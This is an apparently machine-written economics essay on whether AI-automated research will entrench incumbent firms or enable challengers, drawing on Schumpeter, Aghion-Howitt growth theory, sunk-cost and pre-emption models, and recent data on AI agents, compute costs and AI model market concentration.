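# Will automated research entrench incumbents or revive creative destruction?

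## The question and the economics behind it

Automated research is research and development in which AI systems do most of the work that human researchers used to do. It is furthest along inside the companies that build AI, and firms in other industries, including drugs, materials and software, are adopting it. Economists disagree about how it will affect competition. Some expect it to strengthen incumbents, the firms already established in a market. Others expect it to help challengers, the new or smaller firms that try to displace them (economists usually call these entrants). The question is whether the largest or the newest firms would gain more if any firm could rent an automated research team by the hour.

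Such research already has an hourly price. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an experiment in which AI agents (programs that plan and carry out work on their own) tackled an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI and to conduct experiments), or a little over $22 an hour. Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

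Research labour has become cheap enough by the hour that a firm with a modest budget could pay for that experiment, but the richest firms are buying far more hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in compute bills for coding agents. Over 250 working days, that would come to nearly $6 million for a single researcher. At the hourly rate in Anthropic's experiment, $23,000 would buy about a thousand agent-hours, or some forty agents working around the clock, though the comparison is rough because the two companies run different models at different costs.

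### How far automation had come by late 2026

The usual measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and finds that the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

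METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, some of which rest on very few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between one human tester and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

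Using a stricter standard of 80% success, Naam (2026) finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons forecasters extrapolate from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations rely on general benchmark scores, so the error is not all METR's. Some gap is also expected because everyday research seldom has a clear goal and an answer that a program can check. But this gap is too large to treat "27 hours" as a description of what an agent reliably does in a laboratory.

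OpenAI's statements are similarly uneven. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had its "automated research intern", a human-directed system that can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days. Two months later, according to Udinmwen's account of newer OpenAI figures, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. Evidently a system can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail at more than half of those that take two to four hours.

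Judgement is the weakest part of automated research. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people still decide which problems to work on.

It is harder to establish how much all this speeds up AI research as a whole. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the main conclusion of METR's October 2026 investigation inside Anthropic, which was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their pace of March 2024 to October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses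 that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence to remove details that could speed up other developers, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The redactions are weak evidence that rivals could use the hidden methods, since Anthropic would otherwise have little reason to hide them.

### Two kinds of research and three groups of firms

When an AI developer automates its own research, it gets a better model, which can then do better research. A drug company that rents the same AI agents gets candidate molecules. It must still make them, test them in people and win a regulator's approval, and a successful drug does nothing to improve the agents. Materials research also has a physical step, because someone eventually has to make the sample. Software is closer to AI research, but it has delays too. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a security programme, Anthropic's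 Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws, and Anthropic reports that the bottleneck then moved from finding flaws to patching them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones make a related distinction between automating the production of goods and automating the production of ideas. In both cases, they argue, growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Their model is about the growth of a whole economy, and they list the effects on market structure among the questions for future research.

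Three groups of firms have a stake in the outcome. Suppliers, such as Nvidia and Amazon, sell the chips and cloud computing that AI runs on. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train models and sell access to them. User firms, which can range from large drug companies to battery start-ups, buy that access for their own research. Some companies belong to more than one group. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing, develops the Gemini models and uses them in its own products.

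Automated research could make one industry more competitive while entrenching incumbents in another. Suppose a hundred start-ups use rented AI agents to break into the drug industry. Competition among drug companies increases, but the few AI developers and chip suppliers on which all the start-ups depend may grow more powerful. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, warns that a few global incumbents already dominate cloud computing and specialised chips.

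### Concentration, contestability and creative destruction

Concentration is how much of a market its few largest firms hold. Contestability is how easily a challenger could enter and win customers, whatever the present shares. In the textbook example, only one airline flies a route between two small cities, so concentration is total. But if another airline can move a plane there next week and withdraw it without losing what it spent, the incumbent cannot charge much above cost for long. Real routes are less open than this because airport slots and loyalty schemes favour the airline already there. Conversely, a city may have hundreds of small taxi firms but no way for a new one to enter because the council has stopped issuing licences.

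Market shares alone will not show whether automated research favours incumbents. The leaders might keep their shares but have to cut prices and keep inventing because rivals could enter cheaply. Or a challenger might replace the leader and prove just as hard to dislodge.

Creative destruction is growth in which new firms' innovations displace existing products and firms. The phrase comes from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who made it famous in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* in 1942. Schumpeter wrote that "capitalist reality is first and last a process of change," and argued that a theory of firms competing on price in a settled market therefore misses most of what matters. In his view, the competition that counts comes from new products and methods, which threaten existing firms' "foundations and their very lives," in aYpassage quoted by The Breakthrough Institute. A market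 can go through creative destruction repeatedly and still be highly concentrated at every moment, as one temporary monopolist replaces another.

### Schumpeter's two accounts of who innovates

Schumpeter described the innovator in two different ways, and economists have argued over them ever since. The earlier account is in the *Theory of Economic Development*, published in German in 1911. *Schumpeter's New Combinations* (Kurz, 2012) explains how it works, starting from an economy that merely repeats itself, in which firms cover their costs and make no profit. Then somebody introduces a "new combination", which may be a new good, production method, market or form of organisation. Schumpeter used the word entrepreneur only for the person who carries out such a combination, which excludes the head of a firm who only keeps it running (Fraser Institute, 2022). Entrepreneurs are usually not the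 inventors, and their talent lies in picking which existing inventions will sell.

This entrepreneur typically has no money and borrows from a bank. The new credit bids up the price of labour and materials, which works like a tax on firms doing nothing new and moves resources to the newcomer. If the innovation succeeds, it earns a monopoly profit. The profit attracts imitators, output rises, and the price falls towards the new, lower cost of production. Established firms that had been breaking even now make losses and must modernise or close. The entrepreneur's profit eventually disappears too. In Schumpeter's account, development both creates and destroys profit and interest.

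By 1942 Schumpeter had come to see big business as "the most powerful engine" of economic progress, in a passage that Lazonick quotes, partly because of strategies that look like restraints on competition when examined individually. He considered perfect competition, the economist's usual ideal, inferior. He attributed this to how firms now did research. "Innovation itself is being reduced to routine," he wrote, with teams of trained specialists producing what the firm requires and calculating what once had to be glimpsed in a flash of genius.

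Many economists concluded that Schumpeter had changed his mind. Langlois (2026) rejects this, and the textual evidence supports Langlois. The 1934 English edition of the earlier book already claims that entrepreneurs will lose importance as more things become calculable, with the same comparison to the decline of the military commander. The two pictures differ because Schumpeter thought capitalism itself was passing from an age of outsiders to an age of organised research. Langlois also thinks this forecast was wrong. Corporate laboratories produced many important ideas but only a few innovations, because science cannot replace practical knowledge of particular times and places, such as a sense of what customers might want.

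### Why automated research reopens the dispute

AI agents that work to a specification, at a known price per hour, closely resemble the routine innovation that Schumpeter predicted. Anthropic describes its own field similarly, saying that breakthroughs arrive years apart, most progress is incremental, and research at scale is "mostly a function of tools and resources". In Schumpeter's 1942 account, however, routine innovation belonged to the large corporation, which employed the teams of specialists. A firm that rents agents does not need to employ those teams. Anthropic says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. An outsider with only an idea and a loan, like the entrepreneur in Schumpeter's 1911 account, could again enter a market, this time by spending the loan on compute.

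Cheaper research could help both challengers and incumbents, as an invented example shows. Suppose a research project costs $10 million, of which $7 million pays researchers and $3 million pays for laboratory work and trials. If AI cuts the researchers' bill by 95%, to $350,000, the project costs $3.35 million, about a third of the old price, and many more challengers can afford it. But laboratory work and trials now make up about 90% of the bill, up from 30%, which gives an edge to a firm that already owns a laboratory and knows how to run a trial. Economists call these complementary assets, meaning what a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it. They also include distribution, factories and experience with regulators.

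Judgement could also affect the outcome. If choosing the right problem remains a human skill, Langlois's objection to Schumpeter still has force, and an entrepreneur with better instincts than the incumbent's research managers still has a role. But it may not remain a human skill. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what to do next, without showing them the outcome. A separate model that could see how each session ended preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 to the human's 51% of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments at which the human had erred, the result does not show that the models have better judgement than its researchers, but it does show that the models are improving quickly.

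Economists hold three positions on where this leads. The first is that automated research entrenches large firms, because they own the compute, data and customers that research still needs. The second is that cheap research lets challengers in, much as in the growth model of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, where each innovator replaces the one before. The third is that the effect depends on how far AI has spread among firms and which tasks it automates, so the same technology could help challengers at one stage and incumbents at another.

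## The case that automated research entrenches large firms

The case for entrenchment rests on four arguments that economists made between 1982 and 1996. A large firm can apply a discovery to more output than a small one, and it can pay for quality that rivals cannot match. It also already owns the assets needed to sell an invention, and it has more to lose if someone else invents first. The arguments are independent, so an industry may still favour incumbents even if one of them fails there.

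### A discovery is worth more to a larger firm

Suppose two firms make the same product, and research would cut the cost of each unit by a dollar. If one makes ten million units a year and the other makes one million, the first saves $10 million a year and the second saves $1 million. The research costs the same in both cases, so the larger firm can justify doing more of it, an advantage economists call cost spreading.

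Within an industry, larger firms do more research than smaller ones but get less out of each dollar. In *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, Cohen and Klepper (1996) attribute the lower return to cost spreading, which is an advantage of size. A large firm takes on projects that a small firm would skip, because even a modest improvement is profitable when it applies to enough units. Many economists had previously concluded from the lower return that size was no advantage.

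A simplified example shows what automation might do. Suppose that spending x on research lowers the cost of each unit by A√x, where A is the productivity of research. The square root gives research diminishing returns, so quadrupling the spending only doubles the cost reduction. A firm with output q saves qA√x and pays x, so it maximizes its net saving by spending A²q²/4, which lowers its unit cost by A²q/2.

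If A² is 0.02, a firm with an output of 10 spends 0.5 on research and cuts its unit cost by 0.10, while a firm with an output of 1 spends 0.005 and cuts its unit cost by 0.01. Per dollar of research, the large firm's cut is a tenth of the small firm's (0.2 against 2). But the large firm applies its cut to ten times as many units, so both firms save two dollars for every dollar they spend.

Now suppose both firms rent the same AI agents, which double A. The cuts become 0.40 and 0.04, so the large firm's cost advantage grows from 0.09 to 0.36 per unit. The ratio between the cuts is still ten to one, but the difference matters in a price war. If the two firms started with equal costs, the large one could now profit at a price where its rival loses money on every sale.

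In this version the small firm can spend as little on research as it likes, but real research usually has a fixed cost, such as the cost of a laboratory, a data system or a few experts. Suppose that cost is 0.1. Before automation, the small firm would gain only 0.005 from research, so it does none. Doubling A raises the gain to 0.02, still less than the fixed cost. But if automation also lowers the fixed cost to 0.01, the small firm starts doing research.

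| | Large firm's cost cut | Small firm's cost cut | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation, fee of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A doubles, fee still 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A doubles, fee falls to 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The smallest output at which research is profitable falls from about 4.5 to 0.7. More firms do research, but the largest firm is much further ahead than it was before automation.

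Some evidence supports the entry fee. Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987) found in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity* that the size of a business unit affects whether it does any research. Among units that do some, size has no effect on research intensity, usually measured as research spending relative to sales. The example therefore exaggerates, because its large firm spends ten times as much on research per unit of output as its small one. A curve on which the cut grows with the logarithm of spending fits the finding better. On that curve, doubling A doubles the large firm's advantage instead of quadrupling it.

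The cost-spreading advantage also depends on a firm having to use its discovery itself. A small firm that can license its discovery, or grow quickly because of it, does not need a large output already. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field (Gilbert 2006), reports that Cohen and Klepper found business-unit size had a weaker effect on research spending in industries where licensing was common or growth was fast. Once business-unit size was taken into account, the firm's total sales explained almost nothing more, so a conglomerate has no special advantage in a small division.

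Large firms' advantage should be greatest in research on production processes. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries*, reasoned that a process improvement is harder to sell separately than a new product and does less to help a firm grow. By this logic, a start-up with a promising molecule is not at much of a disadvantage, because it can license the molecule to a large drug company. But an AI developer that finds a way to run its models 1% more cheaply can hardly sell the method without revealing it, and the saving is worth most to the developer with the most customers.

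### Why a growing market may not make room for more firms

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) offers a reason why a growing market might not fill up with more large firms, which cost spreading does not explain. Sutton tested it on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. If the sunk cost of entry is fixed, as with a standard factory, a market twice the size has room for more factories. But firms choose how much to spend on advertising and research, which economists call endogenous sunk costs. If that spending improves the product without adding much to the cost of each unit, the best firm can undercut worse ones. Doubling the market then raises the reward for being best, so firms spend more to get it and the cost of competing rises with the market.

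A better newspaper needs more reporters, whose salaries are the same however many copies it sells, while a better restaurant needs better ingredients and more staff for every meal. In *Product Quality and Market Size*, Berry and Waldfogel (2002) compared American metropolitan areas and found that one with twice the population had about twice as many restaurants. It had about 43% more daily newspapers, but only 17% more after an adjustment for their unequal circulations. Among the 25 largest cities, only New York had three major metropolitan dailies. Larger cities did have better newspapers, which were longer, had larger staffs and won more Pulitzer Prizes per journalist.

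Symeonidis found a similar split in British manufacturing. In industries with ordinary entry costs, larger markets were less concentrated, but this relationship did not hold where firms spent heavily on advertising or research.

Automated research could strengthen this effect. In a later book, Sutton explained concentration in high-technology industries with a parameter, alpha, which Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* describes as the extent to which a firm can benefit from its research spending. AI agents might raise alpha, because a firm can deploy a thousand of them in an afternoon but could never have hired a thousand good scientists. Cheaper research would then not lower the cost of competing, because rivals would buy more hours of it, as OpenAI's heaviest users already do.

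The argument fails where quality comes from variable costs, as in restaurants. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that AI might be moving that way. Developers used to improve models mainly by spending more on training, a cost that does not depend on the number of customers. If they instead let the model do more computation for each answer, the cost rises with every customer, and smaller companies may find it easier to compete. This is a good objection for the sale of AI services, but it applies less well to research. When a firm runs agents for a month to find a better battery, the computation is a sunk cost, which stays the same whether the firm later sells a thousand batteries or a billion.

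Small firms can also survive by offering a different product. Berry and Waldfogel list 18 daily newspapers in the New York region, most of them confined to a single county. A firm with a specialised AI model or a drug for a rare disease may survive in the same way, although it hardly threatens the leader.

### What a firm needs besides the invention

Inventors often earn little from their inventions while imitators and customers do well. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, explained that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* sets out this framework. It traces the ease of copying mainly to the nature of the technology and the strength of legal protection, and notes that patents work less well in practice than in theory.

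Automated research probably makes copying easier, because agents that can design a product can also help reverse-engineer one. If so, incumbents could still take most of the profit even if start-ups do most of the inventing. Suppose a start-up builds a better AI assistant for spreadsheets. Microsoft can build something similar and add it to Office, which its customers already use, while the start-up has to find and persuade each customer. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) notes that Microsoft and Google have both added generative AI to their office software.

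Proprietary data can also favour incumbents. A manufacturer's records of its machines, product quality and suppliers help it adapt an AI model to its business, and a challenger renting the same model lacks them. Public data is also becoming harder to get. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked the software OpenAI uses to collect text. In drug research, *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (1996) found that large research programmes gained from sharing fixed costs and from using knowledge from one project in another. It also found that knowledge from other firms may matter a great deal, so a company's own records are only part of what it learns from.

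A data advantage can wear off. Korinek and Vipra describe a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which lagging firms benefit more from extra data if the value of that data falls quickly enough. Developers can also generate synthetic data, in effect replacing data with compute. Distribution seems harder to replace, since computation can't produce a sales force or a hospital's trust.

Existing assets can hold a firm back. Gilbert describes how new optical technology for printing circuits on silicon gave the camera makers Canon and Nikon an edge over established makers of chip equipment, and how digital photography ruined Polaroid. An incumbent's skills and investments suit the old technology, and its managers tend to prefer the old way of working. Teece's argument is therefore stronger when automated research improves products that incumbents already know how to sell than when it produces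 something that needs a different kind of company.

### Why an incumbent might outspend its challengers

Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and it and a challenger are both trying to patent a rival technology. If the challenger gets the patent, the two firms will compete and earn $30 million each. The patent is therefore worth $30 million a year to the challenger and $70 million to the monopolist, which would otherwise see its profit fall from $100 million to $30 million. The monopolist will outbid the challenger, even if the monopolist is worse at research. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published this argument in 1982, and it holds whenever competition would reduce the industry's total profit, here from $100 million to $60 million.

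The argument needs several assumptions, which Gilbert lists in the later survey. The firm that spends most must be almost certain to win. The patent must block every other way into the market, and the incumbent must face no competition at the start. The old technology must also keep some value after the new one arrives. If the old technology becomes worthless, the challenger can expect the full $100 million and will bid as much as the incumbent. If success is uncertain, an incumbent has a reason to invest less than a newcomer, because part of what it wins only replaces profit it already has.

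Pre-empting many challengers is expensive when research outcomes are uncertain. In Gilbert's example, an incumbent spends twice as much as each of eight challengers, and every dollar buys the same chance of success, so the incumbent has a 20% chance of making the next discovery. To reach even odds, it would have to spend as much as all eight combined. If cheap AI agents raise the number of challengers to eighty, and each spends as much as before, even odds would cost the incumbent ten times as much.

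However, automation could also make research more predictable, which would help the incumbent. In models where a firm is certain to succeed once it has done enough research, a follower that is far enough behind gives up because the leader can always stay ahead. Routine research by AI agents could become almost that predictable, but the agents still fail too often.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument assumes patents cannot be sold. If they can, a challenger that is better at research always wins the race, but it may then sell the patent to the incumbent instead of competing. In the example above, the two firms together earn $100 million a year if the incumbent buys the patent and $60 million if it does not, so they would gain $40 million a year from a sale.

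Etro argues in *Innovation by Leaders* that open entry can make an incumbent invest more than any outsider. An incumbent safe from challengers can protect its current profit by slowing its research. If anyone can enter, others will make the discovery anyway, so holding back gains the incumbent nothing. The result holds only if the incumbent commits to its research spending before the others do, as a firm that has built its own data centres arguably has.

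Evidence for pre-emption through research is weak. Gilbert concludes that most tests do not support it and cites a study of German firms by Dirk Czarnitzki and Kornelius Kraft, in which new entrants invested more in research than incumbents did. But in a companion study, incumbents spent more than entrants on licences for other firms' technology. Gilbert's explanation is that the highest bidder reliably gets the licence, but the firm that spends the most on research may not make the discovery.

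This distinction is useful for automated research because compute is also sold to the highest bidder. An incumbent cannot be sure of making a discovery first, but it can sign a long contract for chips that a challenger would otherwise use. Korinek and Vipra argue that the leading AI developers have already pre-empted scarce inputs in this way, including compute, data and skilled people. How much this matters depends on whether a challenger can substitute cheap research labour for compute.

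### Korinek and Vipra on the market for AI models

Korinek and Vipra apply much of this reasoning to foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. Training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 took an estimated $130 million of compute. A year later OpenAI charged a dollar for 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, from GPT-4o, which was probably close to the cost of producing them. The developer with the most users can spread its training costs over all of them, and it can sell the same model for editing text, checking code and planning holidays.

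As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027, leaving only a handful of companies and governments able to pay. Korinek and Vipra see a growing tendency towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. But the market is growing too, and they leave open whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

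They also worry that AI will follow digital platforms, where years of loss-making competition left one or a few survivors. User inertia makes this more likely. Network effects are weaker for AI than for social networks, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. But a leading AI firm may also be able to use its better models to develop the next ones faster, an advantage that platforms didn't have.

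Ties between suppliers, developers and user firms may also favor incumbents. Through its investment in OpenAI, Microsoft became the company's exclusive cloud provider for a time, and OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4. A few months' head start matters more when the model can do research. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) now counts selective access to the most capable models among the main risks to competition.

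Yet Korinek and Vipra found a fiercely competitive market. GPT-4 was well ahead when they wrote their first draft in September 2023, but a year later 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4. In open-ended comparisons, users preferred the top-ranked model to the fifth-ranked one only 57% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 18 months, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as proof that the market is contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite sum". That is a demanding condition, and Musk also owned a social network that could supply data. xAI's success is therefore evidence that a very rich challenger can enter the market, but weak evidence that others can.

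The market has since become less concentrated, even as training costs rose. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's share of model services fell from 65% to 34% in three years, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, fell from 4,558 to about 2,090. A monopoly would score 10,000, and five equal firms would score 2,000. The OECD counts eight developers that offer the best available performance at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and finds that developers typically stay on that list for only a few months.

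These figures are evidence against the prediction that one developer would soon dominate. They are weaker evidence against entrenchment by a small group, since *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the four largest firms still hold 81% of the market. Prices near cost may not last, because firms that cannot recover what they spend on training will eventually leave. Aggressive competition can even favour the leader. Gilbert cites a model by Jan Boone in which the most efficient firm values a new process most when rivals compete aggressively, while the least efficient firm values it most when competition is weak.

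### Aghion's warning from the IT boom

Philippe Aghion is better known for the theory behind the opposing case, but he takes the risk of entrenchment seriously because of what happened after the 1990s. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the information technology boom began with fast productivity growth and ended with rising concentration. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart exploited digital scale and bought other companies, and their dominance gradually discouraged new entrants. The US rate of firm creation fell sharply after 2000. Average mark-ups, the margins of price over cost, rose mainly because firms that already had high mark-ups gained market share. Productivity growth then slowed, although the technology kept improving. Aghion thinks AI could follow the same path unless competition policy prevents it.

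The timing does not prove that the large firms caused the slowdown, and an AI agent that does research is a different tool from a database that tracks inventory. The episode also gives some reason to doubt that today's incumbents will be the ones to benefit. Amazon opened its online bookshop in 1995 and Google was founded in 1998, so two of the four firms in Aghion's warning started out as challengers during the boom.

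## The case that cheap research lets challengers in

The clearest argument that cheap research will help challengers comes from Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 growth model. In the model, a firm that invents a better product takes over the market and earns a monopoly profit until someone else invents a better one. Outsiders pay for research because each hopes to be next. If research gets cheaper, more outsiders try, and each leader loses the market sooner.

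### How cheaper research shortens a leader's reign

*What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013) sets out the argument. In a simplified version, the leader earns a profit of π a year and challengers replace leaders at a rate of μ per year, so a leader lasts 1/μ years on average. Let V be the value of being the leader and r the interest rate. An investor would want a return of rV a year, and the leader's position returns π minus μV, the expected loss from being replaced. Setting the two equal gives rV = π − μV, so V = π/(r + μ).

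A challenger compares V with c, the average cost of the research behind one successful innovation. If V is higher than c, research is profitable and more challengers enter. Their entry raises the replacement rate μ, which lowers V until it equals c. At that point, μ = π/c − r.

Suppose π is $10 million and r is 5%. If a success costs $50 million, μ is 0.15 and the average leader lasts 6.7 years. If AI halves the cost to $25 million, μ rises to 0.35 and the average leader lasts only 2.9 years. Challengers put the saving into more research, so their total spending, μc, rises from $7.5 million to $8.75 million a year and buys more than twice as many innovations.

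In the full model, people choose between research and production, so c is a researcher's wage divided by how productive research is. AI that makes research more productive lowers c. The model also predicts that economies with faster turnover grow faster, but Aghion and Howitt do not count all of this turnover as a gain. An economy can do too little research, because later inventors also benefit from a new product, or too much, because part of the inventor's reward is profit taken from the previous leader.

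The result depends on π staying the same. If cheap research lets several firms reach the same invention at once, they must share the market or cut prices, which lowers π. If π halves along with c, μ does not change.

Faster replacement can discourage innovation. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that if some steps still need human researchers, AI could slow growth or end it, because people won't invest in an innovation if they expect to lose the profits quickly. Suppose an innovation takes $25 million of human work, but AI makes it so easy to improve on that an innovator keeps the lead for only a year on average. At a profit of $10 million a year, the lead is worth about $9.5 million, so nobody would spend $25 million to gain it.

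### What a challenger pays

The price of AI work has fallen much faster than in this example. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. At 13-fold a year, the AI work in Anthropic's $18,000 supervision experiment would cost about $1,400 a year later.

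The price of a new capability falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down. A challenger with little money can save a lot by waiting, but an incumbent that pays the early price can use the capability in the meantime.

These figures are uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. The cost of answering test questions also excludes much of the cost of research. A firm has to pay for checking the work and for people to decide whether to trust it, and there is no reason to expect these costs to fall at the same rate.

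Costs that AI does not reduce limit how short a leader's reign can get. If researchers account for 70% of the cost of a $50 million innovation, as in the earlier example, and AI cuts that portion by 95%, the innovation would cost $16.75 million and the average reign would be 1.8 years. Making the AI work completely free would shorten the reign only to 1.6 years. After the first large cut, cheaper AI therefore has little effect on the reign, and the number of challengers that enter depends mainly on the price of laboratory work and trials.

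The effect of cheaper research also depends on whether a challenger needs to reach a fixed standard or beat a rival. A start-up looking for a molecule that blocks a particular protein benefits from every fall in the price of research, because the protein does not get harder to block. A start-up that wants to build the best AI model has to keep up with competitors who are also buying more research. Epoch AI estimates that training costs for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, are rising 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If c rises 3.5-fold, π must rise as much, or fewer challengers will enter.

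Falling prices may even help the leading developers. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are less of a threat than they seem, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. This protects a developer only if it keeps improving its models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that models small enough for a home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less.

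### Whether challengers can buy the same research and win customers

The simple model assumes that anyone can do research at the same cost. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) gives some reasons to think AI makes this assumption more realistic in the industries that use it. Small teams can do work that used to take a large skilled workforce, and less experienced workers gain the most from AI's help. Lower fixed costs also let firms compete at a smaller scale. But small firms may struggle to pay for adoption or to get the data and compute they need. Many of the OECD's examples are illustrations drawn from press reports, so they are better evidence of how AI could help challengers than of how often it does.

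The model also assumes that customers switch to the better product immediately. In practice, a challenger has to find and persuade them. Suppose half of the original $50 million goes to research and half to winning customers. Halving the cost of research then lowers the total only to $37.5 million, and the average reign falls to 4.6 years instead of 2.9. Even free research could not bring it below 2.9 years.

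AI might reduce this cost as well. The OECD expects AI search and recommendation systems to make it easier for customers to compare products, which should help an unknown firm with a good product. It also warns that a system with hidden or biased rankings could steer customers towards particular suppliers. If the company that runs the system also sells a competing product, the challenger may gain very little.

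The least realistic assumption is that leaders do no research of their own. Aghion and Howitt's first model included it and predicted that more competition would reduce innovation, because competition lowers the profit a winner can expect. Data on British firms showed the opposite, and in *The Creative Destruction Approach to Growth Economics*, Aghion and Howitt (2023) trace the error to this assumption. In their revised model, leaders innovate too, and a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can overtake.

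Aghion and Howitt compare the firms to students in a class that a very good new student joins. The other top students work harder to stay ahead, while the weakest get discouraged. In the same way, more competition makes firms near the frontier innovate more and can make firms far behind innovate less. Later work on British firms supports this. The revised model is less encouraging for challengers that start far behind. Cheap research helps them if it makes catching up easier, but it also helps the leader move further ahead.

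An incumbent can also respond without inventing anything. Aghion and Howitt think firms are tempted to use the profits from their last innovation to prevent the next one, for example through defensive patents or political influence. In South Korea, large conglomerates had used their wealth to resist rules that would have increased competition. The 1997–98 financial crisis bankrupted some of them, including Daewoo, and weakened others. Patenting and entry by other firms then rose in every industry. The crisis changed much else in Korea, but the timing suggests that the conglomerates had been holding other firms back.

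### Why an incumbent may want an innovation less

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a firm with no profits to lose, because part of what the monopolist earns from the new technology only replaces what it earned from the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose that customers would take 20 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. Each unit costs $10 to make. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $15, which sells 5 units and earns $25. If an invention lowers the unit cost to $8, the monopolist charges $14, sells 6 units and earns $36, a gain of $11. In a competitive industry, the price before the invention is $10 and customers buy 10 units. Someone who invents the same process can license it to every firm for $2 a unit and earn $20.

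An inventor who can license to a whole competitive industry gains more from a cost saving than a monopolist does, because the monopolist keeps its output low to keep its price high, so the saving applies to fewer units. Cost-spreading is also the reason a large firm has more to gain than a small one, but here it favors the inventor over the monopolist.

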